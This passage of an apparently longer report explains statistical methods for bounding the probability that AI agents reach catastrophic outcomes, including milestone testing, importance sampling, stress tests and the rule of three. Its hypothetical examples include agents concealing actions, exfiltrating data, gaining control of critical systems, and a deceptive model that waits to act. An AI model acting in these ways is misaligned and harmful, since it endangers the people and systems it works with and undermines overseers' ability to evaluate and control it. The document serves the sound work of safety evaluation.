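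Having few saved states can make the estimate imprecise even without such a group. Suppose only seven runs pass the first milestone, and the chance of passing the next has a standard deviation across their states equal to its average. Having only seven states then contributes a relative error of about 38%, which more runs from the same states can't reduce. In the example with five milestones, each batch of 1,000 runs saves about 100 states, and the same variation would raise the total error from 21% to about 29%, or more if the differences between states persist over several milestones. Matching that 29% would still take more than a million end-to-end runs.

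Testers can also prepare states to study propensity, as Jaipersaud and Creager did when they inserted a harmful choice into a model's transcript. But a model may respond differently to words it didn't write than to its own, or detect that someone has edited the transcript.

### The milestone method and its test

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed using prepared states to measure dangerous capabilities. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests this proposal, called the *milestone method*. Testers divide a task into milestones that the agent must complete in a fixed order. They start the agent at each milestone, giving it a human-written solution to the earlier ones, then multiply the success rates.

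Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each part depended on the result of the one before. Most came from GAIA, a set of problems for general AI assistants, and required the agent to use a computer terminal, run Python code or solve problems in logic and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted most of them, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo attempted some easier ones. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. Runs at later milestones started from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone, as in multilevel splitting, rather than from human-written solutions.

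They then compared the estimates with the true end-to-end success rates on ten tasks, under two grading rules. A correct 97.5% interval should miss the true rate on about one task in 40. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct answer to every milestone in the prescribed order, the estimates agreed well with the true rates, and only one of the ten true rates lay outside the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten lay outside, and the estimates were consistently too low.

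The method went wrong because agents could reach the right answer without following the milestones. Multiplying probabilities along the main route leaves out every other route, as it does for harm that skips an early step. Suppose an agent finishes a task in the prescribed order 20% of the time and in some other way 30% of the time. The method will estimate 20% when the true rate is 50%, and more runs will only narrow the interval around 20%. Højmark and colleagues prove that the method's variance is never larger than that of direct counting when each milestone gets as many runs as the end-to-end test, but in this case a smaller variance makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

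For dangerous capabilities, underestimating is a more serious mistake than overestimating. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex. Their example is a large program with several faults, which an agent could fix in many orders. The biology trial had the same problem with its virus production milestone, which some people skipped.

Testers can reduce the bias by defining a milestone as a result that every route must produce, rather than an action on the route they expect. For example, an agent that copies data out of a closed network must send something across the network's boundary, whichever account or software fault it uses, so "data crossed the boundary" is a safer milestone than "the agent logged in as the administrator". Testers can also make an easier version of the task, in which end-to-end successes are common enough to count, and check whether the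 product of the links' success rates agrees with the observed end-to-end rate.

The 2024 test had to use fairly easy tasks for the same reason. A hundred end-to-end runs can check an estimate of 10%, but not an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The good agreement under the stricter grading therefore supports the multiplication, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate for the much rarer successes it was meant to estimate.

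### Why expert help did worse

Phuong and colleagues had a second method for milestones the agent never passed. Each time the agent has to act, it produces several continuations, and a program sorts them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first continuation that seems to make progress. Picking continuation number *i* multiplies the estimated probability of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

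In the test by Højmark and colleagues, this method's estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were consistently too low. Each step multiplies the estimate by at most 1/2, even if almost any continuation would have worked, so an agent that gets ten easy steps right without help would receive an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024.

The expert's choices are a form of *importance sampling*, in which researchers make a rare event common and then correct the estimate for the change. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the correction. If an outcome has probability *p* under ordinary conditions and *q* under the changed ones, each occurrence counts as *p*/*q* of an event. Suppose an agent ordinarily chooses a harmful option 1 time in 1,000, and researchers alter it to do so half the time. Each harmful choice then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, of an event. If 50 of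 100 altered runs end in the harmful choice, the estimate is 50/500 divided by 100, or 1 in 1,000, which matches the ordinary rate.

The expert method uses a fixed formula in place of *p*/*q*. For a step at which nearly every continuation makes progress, the correct weight is close to 1. Correct weights don't guarantee a good estimate. Beck and Zuev point out that the altered version must be able to produce every form of the event that the ordinary one can. Even then, the result can be very poor if the weights vary widely, because a few heavily weighted samples may determine it. The ideal alteration would produce only the rare event, in its natural proportions, and a single sample would then give the exact answer, but constructing it would require already knowing the event's probability.

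### Rare outputs of language models

Højmark and colleagues recommended looking for better methods in the research on rare events. Several 2026 studies applied such methods to language models, but each estimates something about a single output, not an agent's progress through several steps.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then mix it with the original to keep the two from differing too much. They sample from the resulting model and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate,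 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

The test of the method covered five fairly small open-weight models and a standard set of 313 harmful requests, with 10,000 direct samples for each request. The method's estimates generally agreed with the direct counts and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and even one would make the direct estimate ten times too high. The test is therefore good evidence that the method works for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but little evidence that it works for smaller ones.

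Some published estimates are far smaller. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's Phi-4 has a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate is 1.5 in 1,000. Even if the first figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the two are so far apart that a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what happens when people phrase the request their own way.

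The method requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues have tried it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They give a formula for longer conversations, which multiplies the weights from each turn and requires another model to simulate the user. The product varies much more than the individual weights. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even if all 500 sampled conversations were harmful, the relative error would be about 6% with one turn and more than 600% with ten. An agent's session may contain hundreds of turns, so researchers would have to keep their changes to the agent small or make them at only a few decisions.

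Splitting avoids this build-up of weights, because each level only requires a count. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use it to estimate how often a model chooses one particular token as the most likely next one, given random input. Their target probabilities lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Small changes to a text can have abrupt effects, so they change the internal numbers from which the model calculates its choice, rather than the text itself. The score for each set of numbers is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor. This lead starts out negative. At each level, the method discards the sets with the lowest scores, copies the others and changes the copies slightly. It reaches the event when the lead becomes zero.

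They compared their estimates with reference rates that earlier researchers had obtained by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of three small models. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the rarest reference rates have relative errors of nearly 50%. Older methods that searched for suitable texts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Another older method, which recombines parts of a model's internal numbers as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

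Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking of the last two methods depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. When they penalised errors in both directions roughly equally, the new method did better or about as well. When they penalised underestimates much more, the older method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer the older method. A method that is less accurate on average can therefore be the better choice, provided its users know which way it errs.

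These results come from a setting much simpler than an agent's work. The models had only one to four layers, and the inputs were random sequences of unrelated tokens. The method may also find internal numbers that no real text would produce. An agent's session includes thousands of tokens and replies from other systems, so a single set of internal numbers near the model's output doesn't describe it. Parulekar and Liu did not study failures that develop over several steps, which they leave to future work.

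Commercial models usually don't expose their internal numbers. Eshra and colleagues, who used rising thresholds on a score to estimate how often replies are extremely long and repetitive, only need to send prompts and read the answers. They generate each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers, using a smaller open model's vocabulary to help turn the numbers into text. They can therefore change the numbers slightly and use subset simulation, with a tenth of the samples passing each level. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, they estimate that a reply reaches 20,000 tokens about 3.4 times in 10,000 prompts. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many would produce only about one such reply. If the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, compared with about 90% for direct sampling.

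In the four configurations where the method was compared with direct sampling, its average over five runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct estimate. The paper does not claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities. Replacing the model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, because the method then draws different prompts.

Subset simulation also works best when small changes to a severe case usually produce other severe cases. The large effect of rewording in the study by Angell and colleagues suggests that this condition may often not hold for harmful behaviour. Finding a suitable score for an agent is also a problem. The length of a reply rises gradually towards any threshold, but an agent looking for a password may be no closer to concealing its actions than one that isn't. And if each run takes several hours, even 3,700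 runs would be expensive.

The sampling method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* is closer to restarting an agent's session. The researchers estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method cuts a story, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours hard-to-read text. Repeating this produces many rare stories, which the researchers reweight to recover their natural frequency. Testers could cut and continue an agent's transcript in the same way, but they would also have to restore every file and simulated system to its condition at the cut. The researchers could draw millions of samples because the model has only a few million parameters.

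### Stress tests

Testers can also make late steps more frequent by changing the conditions instead of the starting point. They might leave a password where the agent will find it, remove a safeguard, or tell the agent it will fail unless it breaks a rule. In such a *stress test*, an agent that would conceal its actions once in 100,000 ordinary sessions might do so in 30% of runs.

Many capability tests are stress tests in this sense, including the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests on undefended simulated networks. Their completion rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often an attack on a real, defended company would succeed.

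Comparing two versions takes far fewer runs under stress. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% with the usual 80% power takes about 120 runs per version, whereas detecting a halving at step 4 in the invented agent's ordinary sessions took 4.7 million. The result applies to ordinary use only if the version that does better under stress also does better without it, which may not be true. In the study by Angell and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times. After about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed, and after 10,000 the Llama model had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 64% for Qwen.

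An analyst who wants a rate for real use has to correct for the change of conditions, as in importance sampling. Let *f* be the share of real sessions in which the stressful conditions occur, *s* the rate of the late step under those conditions, and *b* its rate in all other sessions. Then

real rate = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

The stress test measures *s*. The analyst can sometimes estimate *f* from ordinary records, because an exposed password or a missing safeguard is visible whether or not the agent does anything wrong. If the conditions occur in 1 session in 10,000 (*f*) and the late step follows in 30% of those sessions (*s*), these conditions contribute 3 cases of the late step per 100,000 sessions.

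The remaining term is harder to estimate. If *b* is 1 in 10,000, a few hundred ordinary test runs would probably show no cases, yet ordinary sessions would contribute about 10 cases per 100,000, more than three times as many as the stressful ones. If the test relies on a condition that never occurs in real use, such as an instruction that no customer would give, *f* is zero and the result is not direct evidence of the real rate.

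Conditions also vary in degree. In the three versions of Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated mailbox, the model acted harmfully in 45.3%, 25.4% and 2.8% of runs, less often the more it had to find out for itself. If 1% of real conflicts resembled the first version, 9% the second and 90% the third, the weighted rate would be about 5%. The first version's rate is nearly nine times that, and the third's is just over half of it. Nobody has measured these proportions for real mailboxes, and the weighted rate would still apply only to sessions in which such a conflict arises.

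Testers can also combine stress tests with prepared states by using stress to bring an agent to a late step, saving its state, restoring the ordinary conditions and starting new runs from there. Angell and colleagues do something similar within a single answer when they have the unsafe version of a model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. With an agent, testers could measure the remaining links under nearly ordinary conditions without relying on a human-written history. The saved transcript would still include the pressure that brought the agent there, so testers would need to check whether removing those passages changes what the agent does next.

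## What does it prove if no late step is ever seen?

An agent may fail every time, even when testers start it close to the harm, and a developer's records of real use may contain no late step. Either result can put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though neither shows that it is zero. An analyst working from real records can get that limit without judging any of the links.

### The rule of three

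Suppose a step has probability *r* in each session. The chance that *n* independent sessions all pass without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *r* is about 3. An analyst who doesn't see the step in *n* sessions can therefore say with 95% confidence that *r* is at most about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. For 97.5% confidence, the bound is about 3.7/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%.

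If the step is necessary for the catastrophe, the catastrophe can't be more probable than the step, so with 95% confidence

*p* ≤ *r*ₖ ≤ 3/*n*

In the five-step chain, if no agent gains control of a critical system in a million sessions, the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is about 3 in a million per session. The counts expected at earlier steps give higher limits of about 1 in 100 from 10,000 sessions at step 1, 118 in a million from 100 sessions at step 3, and 17 in a million from 10 sessions at step 4.

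The latest necessary step always gives the tightest limit, because the number of sessions that reach it can never exceed the number that reach an earlier necessary step. Step 4 was better than step 5 for estimating the probability, because an estimate needs several events, whereas a limit can be calculated without any. Even if one session had reached step 5, the limit would have risen only to 4.7 in a million.

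The limit is safe because it counts every session that reaches step 5 as a catastrophe. For the same reason, it is 300 times the invented agent's true probability of 1 in 100 million.

An empty record may also reflect poor detection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug safety, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a detector catches only one in five events, a million sessions without an alarm support an upper limit of 15 events per million sessions, rather than 3. If recording stops when the agent reports that it has finished, even a perfect detector will miss a program that the agent has left running.

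### From one session to a year of use

Even a low limit on the probability of catastrophe per session can allow many catastrophes when there are many sessions. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University, reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If a session has ten messages, that is 250 million sessions a day, and the limit of 3 in a million would allow up to 750 catastrophes a day.

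Nobody thinks the true figure is anywhere near that, but a million clean sessions can't rule it out. To show that the expected number of catastrophes over some future period is at most one, the analyst needs a clean record three times as long as that period. For one year of use at this rate, that is about 270 billion sessions.

Aviation engineers have the same difficulty with much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* cites a civil aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, which excludes software faults. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by ten thousand aircraft.

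These figures also assume that the sessions are independent. Suppose the late step depends entirely on how a customer has configured the agent, so that either all of a customer's sessions reach it or none do. A million sessions without the late step, from 1,000 equally active customers, then count as only 1,000 observations, and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines this problem for a nuclear plant's protection system. It finds that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software may be very likely to pass a long series of tests even though its probability of failure is unacceptably high. Its method takes the assessor's doubts about independence as an input and calculates a more cautious limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability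 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this approach to self-driving vehicles. It is intended for tests with randomly generated inputs, so it would not make results from a hand-picked set of difficult prompts evidence about ordinary use. No such method can help with a change that lies wholly outside the record, as with the deceptive model that waits for 2032.

### An upper limit is not an estimate

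*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes parts of the body easier to see in a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's known risk. A hospital that treated this limit as an estimate would reject the new agent without any evidence against it.

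They therefore start from what doctors might reasonably have believed beforehand: an average risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

The weakness of this method is that the answer depends heavily on the starting belief when no events have been seen. Suppose two experts both expect the invented agent to reach step 5 once in a million sessions. The first is fairly sure, as if she had already seen one case in a million sessions, and the second is much less sure, as if he had seen a tenth of a case in 100,000. After a million sessions without step 5, her estimate falls to 1 in 2 million, while his falls further, to 1 in 11 million, because he was less sure at the start.

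Statisticians sometimes try to avoid such choices by using a starting belief meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that several standard versions give very different answers when no event has occurred. After ten trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability can be as high as 24% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the version. These starting beliefs also give a 50% chance that the event happens more than half the time, which nobody would believe about a serious drug reaction.

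Using the limit as an estimate isn't always cautious, either, because it can make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder was dangerous and affected about 1 baby in 250,000. With the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%.

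An AI developer could make a similar mistake when comparing two versions of an agent. If the old version never reached step 5 in a million sessions and the new one reached it three times in another million, that is weak evidence that the new version is worse. A developer who used 3 in a million as the old version's rate would see no change.

Drug regulators accept this kind of distortion for the sake of a simple rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators, in their guidance, tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. This can make some of these effects look more common than they are.

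### Forty failed runs

Tests that start from prepared states can lower the upper limit that real use sets on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose ten of a million real sessions reach step 4. Testers then start 1,000 runs from that step, and none ends in a simulated catastrophe. The probability of reaching step 4 is at most 18.4 in a million, and the probability of going from there to catastrophe is at most 3.7 in 1,000, each with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying these limits gives a probability of catastrophe of at most about 1 in 15 million, with at least 95% confidence. This is more than 40 times lower than the limit of 3 in a million from real sessions alone.

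This calculation gives the agent one chance to continue from step 4, but a real agent, or a person using one, may try many times. Researchers can fit a curve to test results and extrapolate to many attempts only if some tests succeed. Even then, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) finds that the standard ways of fitting such curves predict poorly when data are scarce.

A *clean sheet* is a test record with no success at any milestone tested, and an *attempt* is one try at one milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean sheet implies about a campaign of many attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases.

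Suppose a task has *k* milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability *p*, and it has *B* attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass all *k* milestones in a row. Any particular series of *k* attempts is an unbroken success with probability *p*ᵏ, and there are about *B* places where such a series could begin. The chance of completing the task is therefore about

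*Bp*ᵏ

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the *k* successes can come at any of its *B* attempts. There are about *B*ᵏ/*k*! ways to choose which attempts succeed, and each has probability *p*ᵏ, so the chance of completion is about

(*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!

Both formulas hold when *B* is large and the result is small. With 100 attempts and four milestones, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second gives about 4 in a million, which is about 40,000 times as large. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first result and multiplies the second by 16.

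### The same record under two rules

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a test that Phuong and colleagues published with their milestone method. In the task "Implement paper", both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent could have before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

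If each milestone had the same probability *p*, all 40 runs would fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.088. The milestones may of course differ, but among all the combinations compatible with the record, equal probabilities give the highest chance of passing all four in a row. That chance is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. (Taking the worst case for each milestone separately, from its own ten runs, would give 0.31 each and a chance about 150 times as high.)

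If every failure resets everything, *B* attempts contain *B* − 3 places where four successes in a row could begin. The chance of completion therefore stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This count is slightly too cautious, because a new series can begin only after the previous one has failed, and some failed series take several attempts. A computer-assisted proof, which divided the possible combinations of probabilities into more than a million small regions and checked each, raises the figure to 185. At 186 attempts, equal probabilities give a risk just above 1%.

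If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures are enough for only 10 attempts.

The contrast is even sharper for a fixed number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the record limits the risk to about 0.6% if every failure resets everything, but it is compatible with a risk of 98% if the agent keeps its progress. Even with a single checkpoint halfway, after the second milestone, the simple count gives a budget of only 20 attempts.

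Additional testing also helps much more when failures erase progress than when progress is kept. The table gives the number of attempts over which the risk of completing a four-milestone task stays below 1%, using the formula for full reset and the exact calculation for kept progress.

| Failed runs at each milestone | Attempts if every failure resets | Attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
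| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failed runs roughly halves the highest probability each milestone could still have. With full reset, this cuts the chance of four successes in a row by a factor of about 16, so the agent can have about 15 times as many attempts for the same overall risk. If progress is kept, it can have only about twice as many.

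Tasks with more milestones also allow more attempts. If the agent fails ten runs at each milestone, a task with three milestones allows 8 attempts under full reset and 4 if progress is kept. A task with six allows 222,455 and 31. Testers can't get this benefit just by dividing a task more finely, because the agent has to fail every run at each added milestone.

Developers can partly choose whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure or has to start over. A stolen password that still works the next day is saved progress, and so is a file of notes that the agent can read in its next session. Changing passwords and rebuilding machines after each detected intrusion comes closer to a full reset. For the record of 40 failures, that could mean well over a hundred attempts rather than about ten, but only if the developer notices the failures.

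### Where to spend the test runs

If no run succeeds, testers get the tightest limit on the chance of passing every remaining milestone by dividing their runs evenly among those milestones. Suppose a task has two milestones and 200 runs all fail. With 100 runs at each, the chance of passing both in a row is at most about 1 in 2,900, with 97.5% confidence. With 180 runs at one and 20 at the other, the limit rises to about 1 in 1,100, because 20 failed runs don't rule out a fairly high chance of passing the second milestone.

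This differs from the rule for estimating a product of success rates, which gives more runs to milestones the agent passes less often. When the agent passes none of them, testers have no reason to treat one as harder than another.

But a milestone should get hardly any runs if the agent has enough attempts to pass it almost surely. Suppose a failure at any of the first three milestones sends the agent back to the start, but once it has passed all three, it can retry the fourth without starting over. If the chance of passing each milestone is 1 in 100 per attempt, the agent needs about 100 attempts to pass the fourth and about a million to pass the first three. With 10,000 attempts, the fourth milestone gives almost no protection, and further tests there would be wasted. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the best design divides its runs equally among the milestones that still give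 protection and gives a vanishing share to the others. In an intermediate case, where the agent has about twice as many attempts as the fourth milestone takes on average, that milestone should get about half as many runs as each of the first three.

These proofs concern very small risks and large numbers of attempts. With fewer attempts, the best shares can be somewhat unequal, unless the agent keeps all its progress, when an equal split is always best. The number of failed runs needed also depends heavily on what a failure erases. Keeping the risk of completing a four-milestone task below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed runs if a failure erases all progress and about 16 million if it erases none.

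Testers need fewer runs if they account for routine steps. If the agent must always complete a setup action before the first difficult milestone, each new try uses at least two attempts, so the agent gets about half as many tries. In an example with six steps, three of which always succeed, accounting for the routine steps reduces the number of failed runs needed from 78 to 63, for a budget of 100 attempts and a risk of 1%.

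Testers have to choose the milestones and the number of runs before they see any results. If they tested ten milestones and based the limit on the four that never occurred in any run, the stated confidence would no longer hold, because some of those four might have been absent by chance.

### What the tests assume about real use

All these limits for campaigns depend on the transport assumption. When no late step has been seen, this assumption means that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The test runs can't show whether this is true.

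The argument fails if prepared states are harder to work from than the ones an agent would reach by itself. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a longer account of the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, describes a task that the agent completed in 1% of end-to-end runs. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and starting later runs from those solutions made the estimate far too low. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, which was too high. Their early experiments had shown that human-written solutions can bias results in either direction, so testers can't assume that a prepared state makes the task easier.

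A cap on computing, like the token limit in the simulated network attacks, can also make tests harder than real use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such caps changes which tasks an agent can solve, so seeing no successes under a tight cap gives no upper bound on the success rate of an agent whose user pays for more computing. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its failures, since its fiftieth attempt may then be much better than its first.

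Another problem is that the agent may not need the milestones. The longer account gives several examples. In a task by Phuong and colleagues, an agent could have installed a piece of software before signing up for a service, although the milestones put these steps in the opposite order. In another task, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess the answer to a later one from only 12 possibilities. Even if testers saw a thousand failures at the earlier milestones, the agent would still have at least a 1 in 12 chance of passing the later one.

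Some tasks have almost no alternative routes. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order. The researchers expect few dangerous tasks to have such a fixed order, and in 2024 they advised against basing critical decisions on any method they had examined except end-to-end testing.

Attempts may also share a hidden cause, as in the mixture of accidental and deliberate sessions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show the effect with two milestones. Suppose every attempt succeeds in a share *r* of campaigns, perhaps because the network has a flaw the agent knows how to use, and every attempt fails in the rest. Testers who set up a fresh campaign for each run will measure a success rate of *r* at both milestones. Multiplying the two rates gives *r*², but the true probability of completing the task is *r*.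 If *r* is 1 in 100, the calculation gives 1 in 10,000, which is too low by a factor of 100.

The average success rate at each milestone is right in this example, but an agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second. With four milestones, the calculation would give *r*⁴.

If such a cause is possible, the 40 failed runs on "Implement paper" are much weaker evidence. They still limit *r* to 8.8% with 97.5% confidence, but the probability of completing the whole task could then be as high as 8.8% too, rather than the 6 in 100,000 that multiplying gives for four successes in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar result for safety systems that fail only when every component fails. If the components' failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

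Testers can avoid relying on separate milestones by running whole campaigns from the beginning. They then don't have to assume anything about the milestones, the routes between them or what progress a failure erases. But to show with 97.5% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, they would need about 370 campaigns with no completions. At 100 attempts each, that is about 37,000 attempts instead of 40, and the campaigns would still have to resemble real use.
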